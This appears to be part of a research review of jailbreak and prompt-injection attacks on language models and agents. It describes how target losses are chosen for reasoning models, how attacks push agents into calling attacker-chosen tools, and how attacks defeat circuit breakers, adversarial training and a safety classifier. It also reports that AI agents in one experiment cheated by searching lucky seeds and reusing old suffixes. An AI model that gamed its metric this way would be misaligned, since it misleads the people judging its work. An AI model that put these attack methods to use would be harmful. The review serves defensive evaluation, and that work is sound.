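*Claudini* (2026) improved the search without changing the loss, which was always the target loss for a fixed text. It gave AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, the code and results of more than 30 earlier attacks and had them write and test new search algorithms within a fixed compute budget. The agents mostly recombined parts of earlier attacks and tuned their settings.

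One experiment attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The target text made the model skip its reasoning and return a "safe" verdict. The experimenters optimised each attack on one harmful query and tested it on 40 others. I-GCG, MAC and TAO are earlier variants of GCG.

| Attack | Loss on the training query | Loss on new queries | Success on new queries, % |
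|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30 |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40 |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48 |
| Agents, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75 |
| Agents, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80 |

Attacks with a lower loss on new queries always had a higher success rate. The loss on the training query predicted success poorly, since the three earlier attacks had the lowest training loss but succeeded least often. In one run, the agents began to cheat by searching for lucky random seeds and reusing earlier suffixes, which lowered the training loss but did not help on new queries.

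Loss and success are closely linked here, as expected, because the target text contains the verdict that counts as a success. These results don't show that lowering the loss on an affirmative opening would produce more harmful answers, because that opening is only the start of an answer.

The agents also developed algorithms for forcing models to output random strings. The best of these made Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input, output a chosen word in 100% of tests, compared with 82% for the best earlier attack after automatic tuning. An agent using GPT-5.5 noticed that the suffix was longer than the target and started the search with a copy of the target in the suffix. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new random strings, lower than the 0.26 of Opus's best algorithm, but the method did worse on Meta-SecAlign than the tuned earlier attacks.

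Tuning alone also lowered plain GCG's average loss on random strings from 4.43 to 3.26 across five models, about level with the best untuned attack (3.23). Part of a new attack's lead over untuned GCG may therefore come from better search settings. REINFORCE-GCG ranked near the bottom in this comparison, but *Claudini* had replaced the attack's judge with a count of matching tokens, so the ranking is not evidence about expected harm as an objective.

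### Several short searches instead of one long one

Xiao and colleagues searched for universal suffixes on Llama 2 7B with 20 training requests and tested them on the 200 standard HarmBench behaviours. Ordinary GCG ran once for 500 updates. Their method ran ten times for 30 updates each, continued four of the resulting suffixes for another 50 updates each, and picked the best of the 14 finished suffixes. Both methods minimised the affirmative target loss, averaged over the training requests.

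The method used a modified loss only to choose which suffixes to continue and which to keep at the end. It first excluded suffixes that reached a low loss on too few requests, then ranked the rest by a weighted sum of the average loss over all requests and the average loss over the hardest half.

An invented example shows why this can help. Suppose suffix A has target losses of 0.05, 0.05, 1.5 and 1.5 on four requests, and suffix B has 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 and 1.3. A has the lower average loss, at 0.78 compared with 0.81. But a total loss below 0.69 guarantees that greedy decoding produces the target, and A is below that threshold on two requests and B on three. B also has the lower average loss on the hardest half of the requests, at 0.98 compared with 1.5.

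| How the attack chose suffixes | Success on Llama 2 7B, % |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG, one long run | 43.7 |
| New ranking only for suffixes to continue | 55.0 |
| New ranking only for the final suffix | 65.2 |
| New ranking for both | 78.7 |

The second and fourth rows differ only in how the final suffix was chosen, which adds 24 points. The suffix with the lowest average loss was therefore often not the most successful one. Xiao and colleagues don't report how loss and success varied together across suffixes, so we can't tell from their results whether a lower average loss generally helped.

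Part of this gain comes from a change in the objective, since the new ranking weighs the same losses differently. The table doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because it has no version with several short runs and the ordinary average for both choices. In a separate test with a fixed total of 500 updates, using several starting runs generally transferred better to seven other models than using one, and ten was often best.

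The reported search time fell from 471 to 195 minutes, although both methods made 500 updates. Xiao and colleagues credit the staged search, but staging alone shouldn't make each update faster, so the speedup may depend on how they ran the attacks. Against Yi-1.5 9B, success rose less, from 70.5% to 81.0%. The paper labels the standard deviations for that experiment as placeholders, so it is unclear how reliable this smaller gain is.

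## What should the target be when a model reasons or acts before it answers?

For an agent (a model that can use tools such as email or web search), the best-supported target is the name of the tool the attacker wants it to use, inserted into reasoning the agent has just produced. In one test, an attack with such targets succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 37.5% for GCG with a fixed opening. There is much less evidence for any particular target when a model reasons and then writes an answer, so a low attack success rate against such a model is weaker evidence of robustness.

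### Why a fixed opening fits badly

A reasoning model first writes out its thinking, often hundreds or thousands of tokens of it, between an opening and a closing marker. Then it writes its answer. If $z$ is the reasoning, the probability that the answer begins with the affirmative target is

$$p(y^\star \mid x, s) = \sum_z p(z \mid x, s)\, p(y^\star \mid x, s, z)$$

An ordinary chat model has no reasoning $z$, so one forward pass gives the target loss. For a model that reasons first, the sum covers every possible $z$, so the attacker has to generate some reasoning to estimate the sum. A full GCG run evaluates 256,000 candidates, and generating 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each would take 256 million tokens per request.

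The attacker could save compute by sampling one reasoning trace and computing the target loss after it, but every token swap in the suffix changes which reasoning the model is likely to write. The search could end with a suffix that makes "Sure, here is" almost certain after reasoning the model no longer produces. This is the exposure bias described earlier, with a thousand tokens before the target instead of one or two.

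### A target in place of the reasoning

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues had to choose a target when they tested TARS, their method for training a model to reason about whether a request is safe (*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, 2025). When they applied it to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model's reasoning varied in length by request, averaging 290 tokens for hate speech and 457 for advice it was not qualified to give.

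They considered it infeasible to aim GCG at the final answer, because the reasoning before it can exceed 1,000 tokens. Instead, they placed an ordinary affirmative target directly after the marker that opens the reasoning, so the attack pushes the model to start answering where it should be reasoning. HarmBench's judge scored only the text after the closing marker, or the whole output if the model never closed its reasoning.

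The table compares TARS with a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The figures are percentages under GCG, and the last row is calculated from the others.

| | TARS | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a closing marker | 68.7 | 91.9 |
| Attack success with a closing marker | 7.2 | 17.3 |
| Attack success without one | 16.2 | 21.1 |
| Attack success overall | 10.0 | 17.6 |

Kim and colleagues describe three unusual outputs from the TARS model. In one, it wrote a harmful answer in place of its reasoning, closed the reasoning and then gave a safe answer. In another, it refused straight after the affirmative opening. In the third, the reasoning never ended but contained nothing harmful. The first case is a kind of misspecification that ordinary chat models don't have. The model produced the target and followed it with harmful text, yet the attack failed because that text was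 not the final answer. (A service that shows users the reasoning would still have exposed it.)

### What the 10% can show

The result is good evidence that this attack rarely gets a harmful final answer from the TARS model. It also suggests that the model can often recover after an attack has displaced its reasoning. But it doesn't show that effective suffixes are rare, because the loss included no term for the final answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more compute or a better target could strengthen the attack, though they expect a stronger attack would also do more damage to the models they compared with TARS. One target they suggest but did not test is the beginning of reasoning that leads to a harmful answer. It would match the model's usual format, and the attacker could still compute its loss in one pass.

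Placing the target in the reasoning also complicates comparisons between models. Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another model that answers without reasoning, so the same target starts its actual answer. This model was less safe than the imitation model under GCG but safer under PAIR, where only the final answer was judged. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model without reasoning does worse under GCG because it gives only one answer, while a reasoning model can follow a harmful first answer with a safe one.

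PAIR succeeded on at least 26% of requests to the imitation model, so GCG's 17.6% success rate understated that model's vulnerability. But PAIR succeeded only about 6% of the time on the TARS model. Targeting the final answer did not reveal a hidden weakness in the TARS model, although PAIR searches differently from GCG, and a GCG attack on the final answer might succeed more often.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested a much stronger attacker, who avoided the discrete search by directly adjusting the vectors that represent a few input tokens. More reasoning time still helped the defender on nearly all tasks, but the attack remained quite effective with enough adjustable tokens. Reasoning therefore seems to provide some protection, but less than tests with a weak token search would suggest.

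Even an attacker who controlled the reasoning might not control the answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that models under adversarial pressure sometimes reasoned their way to one option on a multiple-choice question and then answered with another. These cases were not jailbreaks, but they suggest that optimizing for a target in the reasoning may not reliably determine what follows it.

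### Scoring larger models and coding requests

The scoring method also has to suit reasoning. Tan and colleagues compared phrase matching, which they call prefix-based scoring, with GPT-4o's judgement, and included a set of coding requests. The table gives GCG's success rates in per cent.

| Model | AdvBench, phrases | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Coding, phrases | Coding, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 93.3 | 62.6 | 92.7 | 66.1 |
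| Llama 3.2 1B | 68.7 | 39.9 | 80.6 | 63.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 4.0 | – | 12.3 |

Phrase matching would not have worked on GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model of the three. The model's reasoning rarely contains a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry", so the check would have classified nearly everything as a non-refusal.

All three models were more vulnerable on coding requests under GPT-4o's scoring, though Qwen only slightly. Tan and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model checks its own answer for harm, and that harm is harder to recognise in code. This can't be the whole explanation, since the largest increase was on Llama, which doesn't reason before answering.

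They attribute the low success rate on GPT-OSS-20B to its size, but size may not be the main reason. GPT-OSS-20B is also the only model tested that reasons, and the target was an ordinary affirmative completion. The search was also small. Each run tried 20,000 suffixes (200 steps of 100 candidates), less than a tenth of the number in a standard GCG run.

### Rewarding attention to the reasoning

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) isolated the objective in an experiment on a reasoning model. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, they trained a small network to choose among 17 ways of rewriting a prompt, and varied only the reward.

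Their preferred reward depends on the model's attention as it writes its answer. They measured the share of attention to the prompt that fell on harmful words, and did the same for the reasoning. In 100 hand-labelled attempts on Qwen3 8B, successful attacks tended to have a low share in the prompt and a high share in the reasoning. One failed attempt had shares of 4.3% in the prompt and 0.7% in the reasoning, while one successful attempt had 2.7% and 6.8%. They fitted a straight line that separated successes from failures, and rewarded each new prompt by how far it fell on the successful side.

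| Reward | Attack success (%) | Average rewrites per success |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 96 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4's harm score, 0 to 10 | 88 | 2.45 |
| Success or failure | 82 | 3.10 |

GPT-4 also judged whether each attack had succeeded. That should have favoured the reward based on GPT-4's scores, which makes the attention reward's 8-point lead more convincing. However, the paper reports only one success rate per reward, with no spread across runs. Choosing at random among the same rewrites succeeded 64% of the time, so much of the attack's strength comes from the rewrites themselves.

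Lin and colleagues also report 21.3% for GCG on this model, but GCG differs in both objective and search, so the gap can't be attributed to the objective alone. No one has tested whether an attention reward would improve a token search on a reasoning model. The reward requires a finished answer, so a token search would have to generate reasoning and an answer for every candidate it scored this way.

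### Building a target from the agent's own reasoning

An agent usually reasons about a task and then writes a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that a program carries out. Zhang, Yang and Li (2025), in *UDora*, argue that a fixed opening works badly here because agents reason before they act, and because different agents phrase their reasoning differently. Their attack instead edits the agent's current reasoning and uses the edited version as a target:

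1. Run the agent with the current adversarial string, and save its response and the token probabilities.
2. Score every position in the response by how well the target tool's name would fit there.
3. Write the name over the existing text at the best positions.
4. Use GCG's gradient to find token swaps that make the name more likely at those positions, and keep the best candidate.
5. Run the agent again and repeat until it calls the tool.

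The score for position $j$ is

$$r_j = \frac{m_j + \bar p_j}{L + 1}$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the name, $m_j$ is how many of its first tokens already match the response, and $\bar p_j$ is the average probability of those tokens and the next one. Suppose the name has four tokens, and the agent was about to use another tool from the same email service, whose name begins with the same two. If the three relevant probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, their average is 0.6 and the score is $2.6/5 = 0.52$. A position with no match and a first-token probability of 0.05 scores only 0.01. The score needs no extra forward passes, because the probabilities come from the first step.

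This reduces overconstraint, since the attack needs to change only a few words in text the agent already tends to write. The target is still a proxy, because an agent could mention a tool to reject it. But in every round, UDora checks what the agent actually does.

On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, UDora's best single setting succeeded on 89.2% of cases with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 60.8% for GCG. For the paper's headline figure of 97.7%, a case counts as a success if any of several settings worked. Without an attack, the agent called the target tool in 39.8% of cases.

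On Ministral 8B, GCG succeeded 99.4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues explain that this model tends to write the tool call immediately, even when told to reason first. That fits their argument that reasoning makes a fixed opening fail, but it is not strong support because 81.8% of the cases succeeded on Ministral without an attack.

### Using several sampled responses

UDora builds its target from one greedy response, but an agent that samples its tokens may reason differently next time. OPUR, the attack that *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* derives from its theorem on harm-weighted targets, uses up to three sampled responses per step. For each response, it draws four sets of positions at random, favouring those with high scores, and inserts the tool's name there. It keeps the two edited versions in which the name fits best. It then averages the gradient and the candidate scores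 over all the versions it kept, so a swap has to help across several lines of reasoning.

The table gives success rates in per cent, with one sampled response per case. In InjecAgent, the attacker's text is hidden in data that a tool returns, and in WebShop it is part of a product's title. The UDora column shows its best result across the paper's settings.

| | GCG | REINFORCE-GCG | UDora | OPUR |
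|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5 | 50.6 | 61.9 | 75.0 |
| AgentHarm, Ministral 8B | 89.2 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| InjecAgent, Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | 47 | 46 | 49 |
| InjecAgent, Ministral 8B | 31 | 38 | 34 | 40 |
| WebShop, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 6.7 | 18.3 | 26.7 |
| WebShop, Ministral 8B | 6.7 | 6.7 | 28.3 | 36.7 |

OPUR's clearest gain is its 13-point lead on AgentHarm with Llama. With Ministral, there is almost no room for improvement on that benchmark, and the two-point leads on InjecAgent are a difference of two cases in 100. The REINFORCE-GCG result for AgentHarm on Llama may be a copying error, because all four of its component rates match those the paper lists for UDora with one sampled response.

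Much of OPUR's gain over UDora depends on the number of responses sampled per step. With one response, OPUR succeeded on about 57% of the AgentHarm cases and UDora on 51%. With two, the rates were 63% and 60%, and the wide gap appeared only with three. OPUR also scores each candidate on more edited versions than UDora does, so the two methods may use different amounts of compute even with the same number of responses.

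The test conditions made a larger difference than the choice between the two attacks. UDora's best single setting fell from 89.2% in its own paper to 61.9% in the OPUR experiments. Zhang and colleagues started from a string they had already optimised on another example and generated responses greedily, whereas the OPUR experiments started from placeholder tokens and scored a sampled response. GCG's 37.5% is slightly below the 39.8% that Zhang and colleagues measured with no attack, so the fixed opening may have added nothing under the OPUR conditions.

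### What an exact check fixes

When success means a particular tool call, a program can check for it, so no judge has to decide whether the text is harmful enough. The success condition is also short enough to write down. A consistent objective for that check would be the probability of the required call, summed over all the reasoning that could precede it.

Computing that sum is still infeasible, and the exact call can be too restrictive a target. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, note that tool calls take many tokens and that small formatting errors break them. They used GCG to optimize for a plain sentence in which the agent says what it will do. In a small comparison, this worked better than optimizing for the call itself. So a proxy can be the better search target even when the attacker wants an exact call.

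An exact check can also cover only part of the harm. AgentHarm's tasks each require between two and eight tools, but UDora counts an attack as successful once the agent calls the one target tool without refusing. OPUR follows the same protocol, so its 75.0% is the share of tasks in which the agent made that call, not the share it completed.

Hofer and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a program checks whether the agent actually sent the email or moved the money. They compared GCG with TAP, an attack in which one language model writes readable prompts and another rates the agent's apparent intent from 1 to 10. The ratings were often wrong. On Qwen3 4B, only 52.3% of the attacks rated as successful had worked. These errors could mislead TAP's search, but they couldn't inflate its reported success rate of 44.6%, which was measured with the stricter test.

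## How does the choice of objective change the reported robustness of defended models?

Changing both the objective and the text the search starts from raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 48% on Llama 3 8B defended with circuit breakers. A second group tested the same model with a different judge and a shorter search. It found that success rates differed by only one percentage point between optimizing for the affirmative target and optimizing for a judge's scores. The choice of objective can therefore determine whether a defence looks almost unbreakable, but the size of the effect depends on the rest of the evaluation.

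### What circuit breakers do

The circuit-breaker defence comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, whose first author also led the work on GCG. To make a model disrupt its own representations of harmful output, they fine-tune it on two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, without the requests that would normally trigger a refusal. The other contains ordinary conversations and, for Llama 3, extra examples of correct refusals. If $a$ stands for the original model's activations and $a'$ for those of the model in training, the loss is

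$$c_1 \max\big(0, \cos(a_{\text{harmful}}, a'_{\text{harmful}})\big) + c_2 \,\|a_{\text{ordinary}} - a'_{\text{ordinary}}\|$$

The first term reaches zero when the new activations on harmful text are at right angles to the old ones. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both. Because training uses harmful answers and not attack prompts, Zou and colleagues describe the defence as independent of any particular attack.

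In their results for Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5%, PAIR's from 18.7% to 7.5% and prefilling's from 84.9% to 3.3%, while the model's score on a standard test of conversation barely changed.

The prefilling result matters most for the choice of objective because it estimates $h$, the chance that a response is harmful once it starts with the given opening. If the prefilled text was close to the usual affirmative target, $h$ fell from about 0.85 to about 0.03. Even a search that always produced that target would then succeed only about 3% of the time, unless the suffix also changed how the model continued. We would therefore expect a GCG success rate of about 2.5% whether or not some other suffix could break the model.

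### One search with four objectives

Geisler and colleagues attacked the same defended model with GCG and varied the objective. They used the usual target, AdvPrefix's selected openings, and REINFORCE, which starts from a seed text and uses a judge's scores to guide the search. The table gives success rates in per cent under HarmBench's judge, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

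| Objective | Undefended | Circuit breakers | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual affirmative target | 35 | 2 | 94 |
| AdvPrefix opening as target | 70 | 14 | 80 |
| REINFORCE, usual opening as seed | 73 | 23 | 68 |
| REINFORCE, AdvPrefix opening as seed | 81 | 48 | 41 |

An evaluator who used only the first objective would report that circuit breakers cut successful attacks by 94%. With the last objective, the reduction is 41%.

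The paper's abstract gives a different comparison, from 2% to 50%. The 50% comes from a run seeded with harmful answers from earlier successful attacks on undefended Llama 3. Such answers exist only for requests on which the earlier attack succeeded, so this run left out the harder ones. Geisler and colleagues note that the figure covers a subset but don't give the subset's size. If it was the 73% of requests on which REINFORCE succeeded against the undefended model, half of it would be about 37% of the full set.

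The paper doesn't mark any of the other figures, including the 14%, as coming from a subset. They can't come from the 50 requests used in some of the paper's ablations, because the last attack in the table also has a rate of 47% on shorter answers, and 47% of 50 is not a whole number. So the like-for-like comparison appears to be 2% to 48%.

Scoring whole answers helped much more on the defended model. With an AdvPrefix opening in both cases, REINFORCE led the fixed target by 11 points on undefended Llama 3 and by 34 points with circuit breakers. This makes sense if the defence mainly acts after the opening, where a fixed target gives the search no information. But the AdvPrefix openings were selected on the undefended model, so their estimated chances of leading to harm probably no longer held with circuit breakers in place. Selecting openings on the defended model might have raised the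 14%, though the prefilling result suggests good ones would be hard to find.

The 48% also warrants caution because the same judge supplied both the reward and the final score. Geisler and colleagues note that the defended model often begins to stutter late in its answers. HarmBench's judge may still count an answer that starts well and then breaks down as a successful attack.

### Deep alignment and repeated sampling

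Deep alignment, which Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024 as a remedy for shallow refusal training, also acts after the opening, by training a model to refuse even after it has begun to comply. Both defences are meant to lower $h$, so a low success rate for a fixed affirmative target is weak evidence that other attacks would fail.

Beyer and colleagues tested both defences with GCG on 100 HarmBench requests, using up to 250 steps and StrongREJECT as the judge. In separate experiments, they compared the affirmative target with REINFORCE and with the entropy objective, which only makes the answer's first token more varied. The table gives success rates in per cent.

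| | Circuit breakers, 1 sample | Circuit breakers, 50 samples | Deep alignment, 1 sample | Deep alignment, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entropy experiment** | | | | |
| Affirmative target | 2 | 11 | 4 | 52 |
| Entropy | 1 | 7 | 1 | 55 |
| **REINFORCE experiment** | | | | |
| Affirmative target | 3 | 12 | 6 | 37 |
| REINFORCE | 4 | 13 | 12 | 54 |

In Beyer and colleagues' tests on circuit breakers, REINFORCE led by only one request, both with one sample and with 50. Geisler and colleagues had found a much larger advantage (23% against 2% with the same seed). Beyer and colleagues ran half as many steps, used a different judge (StrongREJECT) and sampled answers instead of taking the greedy one, which REINFORCE-GCG specifically tries to preserve once it is harmful. Any of these differences could explain the smaller advantage. Rescoring Geisler and colleagues' answers with StrongREJECT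 would show how much the judge contributed.

Neither objective did much better against circuit breakers than simply repeating the requests. Beyer and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each unmodified request at a temperature of 1.0, and 13% of the requests succeeded, the same share as with REINFORCE and 50 samples. Some of those successes may be judge errors. On an undefended model of the same size, sampling 1,000 answers takes about as much computation as 11 GCG steps.

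The number of samples also changes how the two defences compare. With one sample and the affirmative target, the success rates in the entropy experiment are 2% and 4%, which look much the same. With 50 samples, they are 11% and 52%. If every request had carried an equal risk, 50 samples would have given about 64% and 87%. The risk under circuit breakers was therefore concentrated on a few requests, while under deep alignment it was spread over at least half of them. (The defences were on different base models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.)

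For deep alignment, sampling mattered more than the objective. Going from one sample to 50 added between 31 and 54 points, while REINFORCE's lead, the largest gap between two objectives, was 17 points. Even that lead is uncertain, because the affirmative target reached 52% in one experiment and 37% in the other, a difference almost as large. Beyer and colleagues describe the same settings for both experiments and don't explain the difference.

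They suggest that the entropy objective works on this model because its training covered only one class of affirmative answers, and the objective brings out others. This may be part of the reason, but the affirmative target did nearly as well in the same experiment, so avoiding the openings covered in training can't be essential.

### Stronger attacks with the same kind of target

An attack with a fixed target can also defeat circuit breakers if the search is strong enough. The original evaluation by Zou and colleagues included an attack that directly adjusts the input token vectors without requiring them to match real tokens. It succeeded on 9.6% of requests. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated this attack with three changes in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*.

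They kept aiming the attack at a target text but replaced the optimiser, which had been very sensitive to its step size. They also started from the vectors of a sentence that asks for compliance instead of a row of identical letters. With the old starting point, the model had produced the target text and then repeated the letter. These two changes raised the success rate to 51.7%. Finally, they generated an answer every five steps, 20 per request, and counted a request as broken if any answer was harmful, which raised the rate to 100%.

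This result does not mean that a suffix exists for every request, because the vectors needn't correspond to any string. For the same reason, a person typing into a commercial service could not send them. Schwinn and Geisler call the threat model unrealistically strong for proprietary systems and relevant mainly to open models, whose users can feed in vectors directly. The attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so it can't rank defences. It is more useful as a sanity check, like an image attack with unlimited distortion. If such an attack fails, as it mostly did in the original evaluation, a fault in the attack is the first explanation to check.

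Sabbaghi and colleagues also used the usual target loss, and their readable prompts are closer to a realistic threat. Their 44% success rate on this model is close to the best REINFORCE result, although the requests and judge may differ. GCG's 2% success rate therefore reflects a particular combination of objective and search, and changing either can raise it.

### Training against GCG

Some defences are designed around the attack that most evaluators use. R2D2, from the group behind HarmBench, is a version of Mistral 7B made to resist GCG through adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacks against the model and trains it to withstand them. Zou and colleagues compared R2D2 with an ordinary refusal-trained Mistral and with their own defence. The figures are attack success rates in per cent. TAP-Transfer reuses readable prompts that another search has already found.

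| Attack | Refusal training | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |

R2D2 looks slightly safer than circuit breakers under GCG, but it is far less safe under PAIR and TAP-Transfer, where it is not much better than refusal training. These attacks differ from GCG in both objective and search, so the table can't show how much each difference matters. When prefilling supplied a compliant opening, R2D2 gave harmful answers almost half the time. This suggests that its training made the opening hard to reach (low $p$) without making the model much safer after it (fairly high $h$). An attack that optimizes only for the opening will make such a model look more robust than it is.

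The comparison is not perfectly controlled. R2D2 had only supervised fine-tuning, so it started from a different model than those in the other two columns. The figures also come from the developers of a competing defence.

### Training against the target loss itself

TrapSuffix goes further by building the attacker's loss into the defence. It comes from Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, and a later version of the paper calls it Snare. They choose a set of 100 rare "trap" strings and fine-tune the model so that a search for the affirmative target tends to run into them. Four terms in the training loss do this:

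- A suffix that contains a trap gets a lower target loss than the same suffix without it, so GCG prefers to keep it.
- The gradient favours trap tokens, so GCG is more likely to shortlist them.
- The loss of trap suffixes stays high enough that the model is unlikely to produce the target.
- With a trap present, the model gives a harmless answer that contains no refusal, which fools attackers who stop as soon as refusal phrases disappear.

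The defence is designed to make the target loss a poor guide for the attacker's search. Du and colleagues report that the loss fell further, relative to its starting value, on the defended models than on the undefended ones, although the attacks rarely worked. This resembles the obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues found in image defences, except that here the attacker gets a usable gradient that points the wrong way.

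The paper's abstract gives an average success rate below 0.01%, but its main results average 0.01 as a proportion, which is 1%. The definition of success is a bigger problem. If the model gives a harmful answer but the suffix contains a trap, Du and colleagues count the attack as defended, because the developer could trace it. They report the number of harmful answers separately, so readers can recalculate the rates. The table assumes 300 attempts per attack (100 requests on each of three models), which fits their other figures. All values are percentages.

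| Attack | Harmful, no defence | Harmful, TrapSuffix | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Probe (a faster GCG) | 30 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| AutoDAN (genetic) | 46 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| JSAA (simulated annealing) | 85 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Transfer | 69 | 30.3 | 0.0 |

The Transfer attack got 91 harmful answers, yet its reported success rate is zero on all three models. Judging by its description, it is the attack of Yang and colleagues, which puts the desired opening in the prompt and requires only the first few target tokens. So the attack with a relaxed objective retained 44% of its success, compared with about 8% for ordinary GCG. The attacks also differ in prompt and search, but one would expect this gap if the defence were fitted to the ordinary target loss.

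Tracing is still useful to a company that hosts a model, because it could block any prompt that contains a trap before answering, and all 91 of these did. To test whether an attacker could avoid the traps and still succeed, Du and colleagues gave GCG the full list of traps to avoid and, in a separate test, allowed it up to 4,000 steps. The success rate stayed at zero. But both tests used the same affirmative loss that the defence had trained against, and neither used the Transfer attack. The test with known traps also covered only 25 requests, and zero successes in 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11% at 95% confidence. GCG's success rate on that model was only 28% without any defence.

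The low AutoDAN figure depends partly on the rule for stopping the search. AutoDAN normally stops when an answer contains no refusal phrase. On two of the three defended models, every answer that passed this check was harmless. An attacker who used a judge to decide when to stop would have kept searching.

### Choosing an attack with the defence in place

The attack that works best on an undefended model may not work best on a defended one. In October 2026, Zhou and Wang tested this in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* with nine fixed ways of rewriting a request, such as putting it in the past tense. For each rewritten request, they forced the model to begin its response with each of its 100 most likely first tokens, sampled 100 continuations, and had a judge estimate the chance of harm after that token. They then weighted these chances by the tokens' probabilities to estimate expected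 harm.

Their defence uses similar estimates to steer the model away from risky first tokens, subtracting 32 times the estimated chance of harm from each token's logit. A token with an estimated 50% chance of harm loses 16, which makes it about nine million times less likely relative to a safe one. For each request, they then chose the rewrite with the highest expected harm out of nine, once using expected harm before the defence and once using expected harm after it. The table gives expected harm in per cent, measured on fresh samples.

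| | Chosen without the defence: before | Chosen without the defence: after | Chosen with the defence: before | Chosen with the defence: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.1 | 56.5 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.2 | 47.8 | 73.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 43.5 | 3.7 | 21.8 | 4.4 |

On Gemma 3, the defence seems to remove about two fifths of the harm if the evaluator selects attack rewrites before applying the defence, but only about a twentieth if the evaluator takes the defence into account when selecting them. The two selection rules led to entirely different rewrites in only 14% of cases, so ties probably explain much of the gap. Several rewrites may be almost certain to work on the undefended model, and only the second rule favours those that will also work on the defended one. On Qwen, the selection rule made little difference because the defence removed most of the harm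 either way.

The rewrites did not come from a token search, so the experiment doesn't show how much GCG would gain from an objective that includes the defence. Zhou and Wang present their defence as a diagnostic tool, not for deployment.

The same weakness affects suffixes optimised on an undefended model. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write suffixes that work on ordinary Llama 2 7B, then tried up to 200 per request on a version with circuit breakers. The suffixes worked on none of their 100 test requests and on 10 of AdvBench's 520. Because they trained the suffix writer on data that didn't account for the defence, these results are weak evidence of what a search on the defended model would find.

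*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest case for adapting attacks. It examines 12 defences, including circuit breakers, and finds none robust. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For example, against two defences that add or mark text in the prompt, a benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while an adapted search had success rates above 95%. Nasr and colleagues criticise evaluators for reusing old attack prompts and for running GCG unchanged with little compute.

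Their own attacks included reinforcement learning, genetic search and a competition with more than 500 people. They changed the search, the feedback and the budget together, so their results don't isolate the effect of the objective. They consider gradient-based attacks on text generally unreliable, but a gradient attack had a 96% success rate against one defence, an optimised safety prompt, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning.

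### What a defence paper needs to report

A developer should first prefill the defended model's response with the attack's target opening and report how often a harmful answer follows. If one rarely does, the developer should use the defended model to select new openings, or use an objective that scores whole answers. Reporting the final target loss alongside the success rate would also help readers see whether an attack failed because of the search or the target. In either case, a low success rate does not establish that the model is robust.

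At least one attack should use an objective that was not used to train the defence. For R2D2 and TrapSuffix, that rules out the usual affirmative loss. The paper should also count every harmful answer as a success and report separately how many of those answers a filter or tracing system would have caught.

As baselines, a reader needs each attack's success rate on the undefended model and the success rate of plain requests sampled as many times as the attack. The two defences that Beyer and colleagues tested looked alike with one sample, and reporting several sample sizes would have distinguished them.

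The number of attempts limits how strong a robustness claim can be. If 200 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. To support a rate below 0.01%, a developer would need about 30,000 failed attempts and no successes, and the result would still apply only to the attacks the developer had tried.
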